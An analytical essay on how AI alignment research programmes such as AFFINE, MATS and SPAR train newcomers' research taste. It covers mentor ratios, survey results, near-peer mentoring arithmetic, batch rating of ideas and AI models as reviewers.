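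Participants in the seminar taught each other. Each picked a topic from a list, read about it, discussed it, and then explained it to someone else, usually one to one. An app collected reading material and let people say publicly which topics they were willing to explain. Someone who wanted to understand a theory of decision-making, for example, could find a volunteer and book a session for the next day. The seminar had planned talks and workshops on four days a week, and participants ran their own sessions on two more. Much of the rest happened around whiteboards, and the organisers consider this time the most valuable part of the month.

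Teaching suits peers because the listener can tell when an explanation doesn't make sense, and the teacher finds out at once which parts they haven't understood. Changing partners also lets each person pass on what they know to more people. One of the organisers gave this as the main reason for preferring flexible groups when Linsefors objected to an early plan for fixed groups of three to five. But explaining an idea is a different skill from judging whether it is worth years of work. Participants did not have to choose a research problem, so they could finish the month without making the kind of decision that requires strategic taste.

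### Participants who wanted to produce something anyway

AFFINE told participants that it would not judge them on what they produced, but found that they didn't believe it. They tried to guess and deliver what the organisers secretly wanted. One attendee recalls, in a comment on AFFINE's retrospective, that halfway through the month the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because participants were focusing far too much on results they could show to others.

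The participants had some reason to be suspicious. In AFFINE's call for applications, the organisers had said they would choose about ten people for a year-long fellowship, based partly on how well they had worked with others, if they could raise the money. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had also warned before the seminar that regular presentations could create pressure to "publish or perish". He suggested giving full credit to someone who presented a basic question they still couldn't answer.

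In the end, the organisers told participants that they were there to do ambitious theoretical work and nothing empirical. They wanted people to "look in the right type of direction". This seems to have worked, but it also means that senior people made the largest strategic decision for everyone. A participant whose best idea was an experiment would have had to postpone it. AFFINE may have avoided tying each newcomer to one mentor's research while still passing on the organisers' own assumptions about what alignment is.

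A peer-led group would have nobody to call such a meeting. Its members might spend the whole month on work that looks impressive, especially if they hope to use it in their next application.

### Nineteen mentors for thirty people

AFFINE's retrospective thanks 19 mentors, including the well-known alignment researchers Abram Demski, Richard Ngo and Vanessa Kosoy. AFFINE had one mentor for every 1.6 participants, while a MATS cohort has about one for every 1.2. These ratios overstate AFFINE's mentoring relative to MATS, because many of AFFINE's mentors came for only part of the month or spoke by video, while a MATS mentor usually advises the same person throughout. The call for applications promised just two full-time mentors on site. Still, participants could ask an expert whenever their peers got stuck, and experts had helped with the reading material.

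AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a request for $179,520 to run the seminar, lists a large pool of mentors as the first safeguard against failure. One commenter thought that much would depend on which mentors the organisers could get.

AFFINE reports that participants gained most of their expertise from one another, but gives no figures. Even if that is right, participants may have been passing on ideas they had heard in a mentor's talk the day before. The seminar is good evidence that peers can spread knowledge quickly through a group that includes experts, but it doesn't show how far the same 30 people would have got with only the app, the whiteboards and the reading list. AFFINE also ran an online version, in which remote participants could watch the talks and meet each other. Comparing the two groups would give some idea of what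 living alongside the mentors added, although the groups probably differed in other ways.

### What the ratings measure

On average, participants rated their willingness to recommend AFFINE at 9.1 out of 10, its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. A month later they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar, which could help anyone who needs criticism of a half-formed idea.

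None of these figures measures research taste. A person's model of a problem can change a lot without becoming more accurate. The averages also include people who wanted to work in policy or public communication and said AFFINE had been more useful to them than events about governance. Refine is another reason for caution, because all five participants recommended it highly even though it completely missed its goal by Shimi's own count.

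AFFINE's organisers are also sceptical of the numbers. They would have liked to measure how far they had freed participants to think without worrying about output, but they admit, "We can't measure that". They believe they succeeded, and point to how often people filled and refilled the whiteboards. That shows people were thinking together, but not whether their thinking was good.

One could roughly measure something closer to strategic taste by having participants write down, before and after the month, which three problems they would work on and why. Researchers who didn't know which list came first could then judge which was better. Their judgments would be no more reliable than other expert judgments of untried ideas, but researchers could revisit the lists in five years, when it might be clearer who had chosen well.

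### Learning about a problem and learning to work on it

Most of the public criticism of AFFINE came before the seminar, in comments on its funding request. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, argued that the organisers had no account of which skills a researcher needs or how to teach them. His own students had often avoided the hardest questions by choosing something easier, or by studying a subject such as linear algebra, where the work may be difficult but the next step is clear. He wanted a programme to teach people to notice when they are confused and to keep going when there is no obvious next step.

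Bagiński replied that the organisers knew about these problems and would try to teach such skills, though they didn't expect most people to acquire them. The seminar was mainly for understanding the problem, and the participants who did best would have the following 11 months to learn how to work on it. But when the organisers reviewed the seminar afterwards, the longer fellowship, which was the part of the programme most relevant to research taste, was still a plan.

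Ngo thought that selecting for "decent team players" was a poor way to find outstanding scientists and might exclude some of the most interesting candidates. An organiser answered that they wanted to exclude only people who would block good conversation, and would welcome those who were merely odd or argumentative. Shimi had found that even a programme looking for unusual minds can end up with similar people, so Ngo's concern is reasonable for a seminar that also depends on everyone getting along.

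These critics were not hostile, and three of them, Mayer, Ngo and Linsefors, are among the 19 mentors. There seems to be no independent evaluation of what participants in either programme learned.

AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and prepared a longer retrospective, which it planned to adapt for publication. The organisers want to introduce the hard problems and the gaps in current thinking much earlier, which is almost exactly what Shimi wished he had done. They also plan workshops in which one person proposes a solution and another tries to break it, an exercise that any peer-led group could copy. They will schedule fewer activities to leave more time for whiteboards, and they plan to give each participant a specific mentor.

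## MATS and ways to stretch senior mentors' time

MATS gives every fellow a mentor from the start, so it is a useful comparison for programmes without mentors. In winter 2023–24, 429 people applied for 63 places. For the summer 2026 cohort, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers. The acceptance rate fell from 15% to about 5%, even though the number of places nearly doubled.

Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. How much they practise strategic taste depends on who chooses the project. In a 2026 cybersecurity stream, the mentors set the direction and give fellows "significant tactical freedom". Another group of mentors starts the summer with a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week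 to try some out before saying which they prefer. They may also pitch their own ideas, but many of the options come from senior people who already think them worth doing.

This makes it hard to tell whose taste a good project reflects. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organisations need. It concluded that research taste is perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. It also reported that three-month projects are often too short to show which researchers can work independently and which do well only under close supervision.

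### Are mentors, good mentors or money in short supply?

The same interviews identified a shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors, even at organisations with money to hire. *Industrializing a small field*, an opinion piece, cites Boyd Kane's stronger view that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because the supply of mentoring cannot grow fast enough. MATS did turn away about 95% of its summer 2026 applicants, but not all of them were qualified, and a lack of mentors is only one possible reason for the rejections.

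More people offer to mentor than MATS can support. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have room for 80. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 115 prospective mentors, of whom 57 mentored 98 fellows. The number of fellows per mentor has also fallen, from about three in winter 2023–24 to 1.7 in summer 2025 and 1.2 in summer 2026. These ratios are rough because some mentors share fellows, but we would expect the number to rise if willing mentors were the main constraint.

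In winter 2023–24, MATS gave many mentors fewer fellows than they wanted because it could not afford more. It had just cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and the savings paid for about 18 of the 63 places. For summer 2027, MATS is offering each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, so 100 extra fellows would cost more than $4.3 million before housing, food and travel.

Good mentors are probably scarce too. MATS asked 12 advisers to rate the 87 people who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25. It generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and some between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It chose these thresholds partly to fit the 80 places, so we can't tell how many more mentors it would have accepted with a bigger budget. But when MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, it found that the least helpful mentors generally had little time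 or little mentoring experience. Accepting everyone who applies to mentor would probably bring in more mentors like these.

In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would have left them less time for their own projects, and 20% said it would have left less time for their other fellows. This helps reconcile the surplus of volunteers with the employers' complaint, because someone may happily give a fellow two hours a week for one summer but be unable to supervise a new employee for years.

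MATS has tried to expand by moving to three cohorts a year in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships that year. It adds that many of these fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so some rejections are due to high standards. MATS itself would rather turn down a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

Those standards are hard to apply accurately. In the three cohorts that MATS analysed, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Mentors could rate only the people who got in, which makes applications look less informative than they are across the whole applicant pool. Still, MATS has probably rejected many people who would have done as well as some it accepted.

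### What participants credit

In winter 2023–24, 38% of the 61 fellows who answered (about 23) called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the others (about 19) chose their peers. The 72 alumni who answered the 2024 survey rated peers slightly higher than mentorship, with 82% saying their peers had provided a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship.

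These peers were unusual, though, because MATS had selected them from a large pool and each had a mentor whose advice they could pass on. One alumnus said the best part of MATS was quickly absorbing how experienced researchers saw the world, mostly from mentors but also from other senior people. The surveys show that fellows valued one another highly in a programme full of experts, but they might have been less useful to each other without those experts.

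In a later survey, in 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped their careers. They mentioned research or technical skills most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS nevertheless concluded that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, which is true only if one adds the other three answers together. A peer-led group that taught research equally well would still struggle to provide the résumé line or the reference. Employers told MATS that an endorsement from a trusted colleague counts for more than interviews or even publications.

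MATS has also asked fellows to rate their own taste. On its scale, 5 out of 10 means that a person can tell when they are stuck but may not find a better direction, and 8 means that they can usually find and pursue good directions alone. Ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points over the winter 2023–24 programme, a little under half the distance between those two descriptions. Fellows reported larger gains in technical skill (1.53) and knowledge of the field (1.93). There was no comparison group, so fellows might have made some of this improvement by doing ten weeks of full-time research without a mentor. When asked, 24% of them said they would most likely have spent the winter doing such research if they had not joined MATS.

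Mentors thought that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year. Of the ten people from that cohort and its extension who answered the 2025 survey, seven had a paper at a top conference. This is only weak evidence that the mentors' forecast was good, because the survey mostly attracted engaged and successful alumni, and their papers need not have been first-author ones. MATS also reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Most fellows therefore stay in the field, but the figure doesn't show how many would have entered it anyway or how well they choose problems.

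MATS could get a rough idea of what its programme adds by following the 63 or so people on its summer 2026 waiting list, who came close to getting in. In 2029, it could compare the problems they are working on with those of the last fellows admitted. Some people on the waiting list will have found mentors elsewhere, which would make the programme's effect look smaller.

### SPAR

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) shows how far mentoring can expand when mentors don't have to be senior. It runs remote, part-time projects that last three months. Kairos, the non-profit that runs SPAR, counted 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025. In spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects without lowering its requirements for mentors.

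SPAR's requirements for mentors are modest. It generally looks for at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so its mentors include many near-peers as well as researchers from places such as Google DeepMind. Its founders intended this from the beginning. When SPAR ran about a dozen projects in spring 2023, they argued that PhD students and some MATS fellows with exciting project ideas could guide teams of undergraduates.

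SPAR mentors spend two to ten hours a week supervising a project, or half an hour to two and a half hours for each of its roughly four participants. The median MATS mentor in winter 2023–24 spent two hours a week communicating with a fellow, so SPAR participants do not necessarily get much less attention. But they spend far less time on research. A SPAR participant works 5 to 20 hours a week for 13 weeks, which comes to 65 to 260 hours, compared with 400 to 480 for a MATS fellow.

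Mentors propose the projects at SPAR too, and participants choose which to apply for. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in autumn 2025 attracted 249 applications and the least popular attracted five. High-profile mentors usually draw the most applicants, but a lesser-known mentor may well have more time to explain how they chose the problem.

A MATS staff member has said they would bet that the average SPAR participant's research has significantly less impact than the average MATS fellow's, though they acknowledged there may be plenty of confounders. This is an opinion from someone with a stake in the answer. Even if it were right, it would not show which programme trains people better, because SPAR accepts people with no research experience and asks for fewer hours. A fairer comparison would measure how much participants in each programme improve per hour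 of a senior researcher's time.

### Research managers

MATS also tries to save mentors' time by giving some of their work to research managers. It tested this in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A research manager met each of Perez's fellows every week, asked about progress, obstacles and computing needs, invited feedback for Perez, and then sent him a summary. Perez said these summaries provided "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins".

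Fellows may tell a manager things they wouldn't tell a mentor, because mentors help decide which fellows continue in the programme and fellows therefore have a reason to hide their difficulties from them. One mentor said the manager's meetings revealed doubts and dissatisfaction that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. Fellows also used the meetings to question what they were working on.

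The reported time savings are small. Over the ten weeks of winter 2023–24, the median mentor gained four productive hours and the median fellow gained ten. Mentoring another fellow for an hour a week would take ten hours, more than the median mentor gained. The mentors who answered gained about 130 hours in total, enough for 13 more fellows at an hour a week or six at the typical two hours. These gains are self-reported estimates, and mentors won't spend every hour they gain on mentoring.

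Most research managers also seem unable to replace a mentor's taste. *About my job* describes the work of a MATS research manager who had studied aerospace engineering and then spent ten years as a product manager in financial technology. It explains that mentors supervise the research and the manager provides separate support. *What I like about MATS and Research Management* describes "research coach" as a better name for the role. Among mentors who had a manager, 40% suggested that more research experience would make the manager better at the job, and MATS said it would give such experience more weight in hiring.

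A peer-led group could fill much of the role itself. Members could take turns running the weekly check-in and sending a one-page summary to an outside adviser, who would then need only a few minutes to find the decision that most needs an experienced opinion.

### A time budget for near-peers

Near-peers can go further and give research advice themselves, and MATS already relies on alumni for some of this. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 programme, each fellow submitted a research plan explaining which risk it addressed, how it would help and what the fellow would do. Ten alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Grading the plans took strategic judgment, so alumni were standing in for senior mentors where taste matters most. MATS did not report whether mentors would have given similar grades.

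The programme's strategy discussions went less well. Alumni and other members of the AI safety community led seven weekly sessions on questions such as which safety research deserves priority. The median fellow attended four, and about half would have preferred fewer sessions. Many wanted stronger leadership from the facilitators. A near-peer who has finished one project may be able to help with a research plan but not be ready to lead a discussion about the direction of the whole field.

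Near-peer mentors could save a lot of senior time. Suppose a 12-week programme has 20 trainees who each need an hour of advice a week. A senior who advised them all would spend 240 hours, or 12 per trainee. If the senior instead met five near-peers for an hour each per week, and each near-peer did the same for four trainees, the senior would spend 60 hours, or 3 per trainee.

| Arrangement | Senior hours in total | Senior hours per trainee | Near-peer hours per trainee |
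|---|---|---|---|
| Senior meets each trainee weekly | 240 | 12 | 0 |
| Senior meets each near-peer weekly | 60 | 3 | 12 |
| Senior meets all five near-peers together for an hour weekly | 12 | 0.6 | 12 |

The trainees still need 240 hours of somebody's time, and the five near-peers each give up four hours a week. In return, the near-peers get regular advice from the senior mentor and practice judging other people's work.

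Mentors give MATS's 120 fellows at least 120 hours a week in total. On this plan, that time could also benefit 480 trainees if every fellow guided four. Fellows would lose about a tenth of their working week. Alumni could provide some of the guidance instead. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. If three quarters of them still work in the field and one in four of those took on four trainees, they could guide about 330 people at a time. That is nearly three MATS cohorts, but only about a sixth of the people MATS turned away in summer 2026.

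### What gets lost on the way

Advice can change as it passes from one person to another. Suppose a near-peer's yes-or-no verdicts on research ideas match a senior's 80% of the time, and a trainee's verdicts match the near-peer's 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 64% of ideas (0.8 × 0.8). On another 4% (0.2 × 0.2), the near-peer reverses the senior's verdict and the trainee reverses it back. The trainee therefore matches the senior on 68% of ideas.

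A coin toss would match the senior half the time, so the trainee's advantage over chance falls from 30 percentage points to 18. Another link of the same quality would reduce the match to 61%. For a trainee to match the senior 80% of the time through one near-peer, each link would need about 89% agreement. Even 80% may be optimistic, because the experienced researchers in TASTE agreed on only 77% of fairly easy comparisons.

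Errors may not be independent, which can make a big difference to the match. It would fall to 60% if the trainee disagreed with the near-peer only when the near-peer was right about the senior's view, and rise to 100% if the trainee disagreed only when the near-peer was wrong. Programmes can help raise the match by showing trainees some of the senior's verdicts and reasons directly, so that trainees can recognise when a near-peer has misunderstood.

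Consulting several near-peers also helps. If three near-peers each match the senior 80% of the time with independent errors, their majority verdict matches about 90% of the time. A trainee who follows that majority 80% of the time would match the senior on about 74% of ideas, instead of 68% with one near-peer. The gain would be smaller if the near-peers had all misunderstood the same senior in the same way.

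The loss matters more when the senior's verdicts are more accurate. Suppose the senior is right about 65% of ideas, and a trainee is equally likely to disagree with the senior whether the senior is right or wrong. A trainee who matches the senior 80% of the time would be right about 59% of ideas, and one who matches 68% of the time would be right about 55%. Using a near-peer would then lower the trainee's accuracy by about four percentage points and save the senior nine hours. If the senior were right about 90% of ideas, the drop would be about ten points. Nobody knows whether 65% or 90% is closer to seniors' actual accuracy in choosing research problems.

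Students in doctoral laboratories improved more when postdocs joined in discussions, which is some reason to think that near-peers can pass on tactical taste. It also matters less if tactical advice reaches a student through a near-peer rather than directly from a senior mentor, because the next experiment can correct both the near-peer and the student. Errors in strategic advice are more likely to go uncorrected.

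### Rating ideas in batches

Olah's rating exercise gives trainees a senior's opinion directly but takes less of the senior's time. If 20 trainees each write ten ideas of a few sentences, and a senior takes two minutes to rate each idea from 1 to 10, rating them all takes 400 minutes, or 20 minutes per trainee. Peers could first remove duplicates and rewrite anything unclear to save the senior time.

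The exercise becomes much more useful if every trainee predicts each of the senior's ratings before seeing it, as Nanda advises for conversations with a mentor. Each trainee then gets 200 comparisons with the senior's judgment instead of ten, without taking more of the senior's time. The larger number also makes progress measurable. If a trainee correctly predicts 75% of yes-or-no verdicts, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points with ten ideas and about six with 200.

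The group has to compare the results with a sensible baseline, because a trainee who rejects every idea will agree 80% of the time with a senior who rejects 80% of them. Asking which of two ideas the senior prefers avoids this problem, since a trainee who always gives the same answer would be right only about half the time.

It would also help to have the senior rate 20 of the ideas again a few weeks later, without saying that they are repeats. This takes another 40 minutes and shows how consistent the senior is, which matters because trainees can't be expected to predict ratings that the senior wouldn't repeat. If a second senior rated the same 20 ideas, comparing the ratings would show which preferences are personal, so that trainees don't mistake one researcher's habits for good taste.

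Batch rating may train people to predict a senior well even if that senior is often wrong, since experts' scores predicted results poorly in the study by Si and colleagues. The senior can reduce this risk by including some old ideas whose outcomes are known, provided that the trainees have not heard of them. Two minutes is also too short to explain most verdicts, so the group should save longer discussion for the ideas where its predictions were furthest off.

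Nanda already teaches many people at once. For summer 2026 he planned to take about 32 people through a five-week online programme before choosing some of them for the full fellowship. In the winter 2023–24 version, he did research live in front of the trainees, gave lectures and brainstormed open problems. The trainees spent the last two weeks working on a project in pairs. Ten of the 30 candidates went on to work with him. Trainees could easily turn the live sessions into a prediction exercise by writing down what they would try next before seeing what he tried.

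Another 14 people attended knowing that they could not continue to the fellowship. They were allowed to do the two-week project, but as far as MATS knows, none of them completed it. Watching a senior researcher takes much less effort than doing research, so a peer-led group that relies on recordings would need some way to make sure its members also do research.

### AI reviewers

Trainees can get criticism of an idea from an AI model at any hour, without using senior mentors' time. The case for this is already strong for tactical taste, because models did well in TasteVal and in the study by Wen and colleagues. Trainees could have a model check their plan before they run an experiment, then compare the advice with the result.

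The evidence is weaker for choosing problems, but MATS's admissions suggest one use for language models. In 2026, MATS had them score applications against written criteria and used the scores to decide which applicants its mentors for empirical research would consider. The AUC for predicting whom mentors would rank was 0.82 across all applicants, partly because mentors could not rank people whom the scores had already eliminated. Among those who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68, and mentors ranked almost nobody with the lowest scores.

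The models therefore seem better at finding weak applications than at ranking strong ones. If the same were true of research ideas, an AI reviewer could remove the weakest 60 from a batch of 200 and save the senior mentor two hours. The mentor should still look at a few of the rejected ideas, since an unusual idea may look weak to a model for the same reason it looks weak to most people.

Beginners may have trouble telling when an AI reviewer is wrong. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically. Trainees could accept research advice in the same way. If they ask the AI first, they may produce better plans without getting better at judging them, so they should write down their own assessment of a plan before they ask.

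To test whether an AI reviewer improves trainees' own taste, a programme could give one to half of its peer groups, chosen at random, for 12 weeks. At the end, every trainee would judge a new set of ideas without AI, and the programme would compare their verdicts with those of several senior researchers. If the groups with the reviewer had written better plans but judged the new ideas no better than the other groups, they would have been relying on the reviewer's taste rather than developing their own.

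Using one model everywhere would also remove some of the independence that makes a second opinion valuable. Groups that consult the same model may all drop the same idea, while groups with different mentors will make different mistakes and probably explore different problems.
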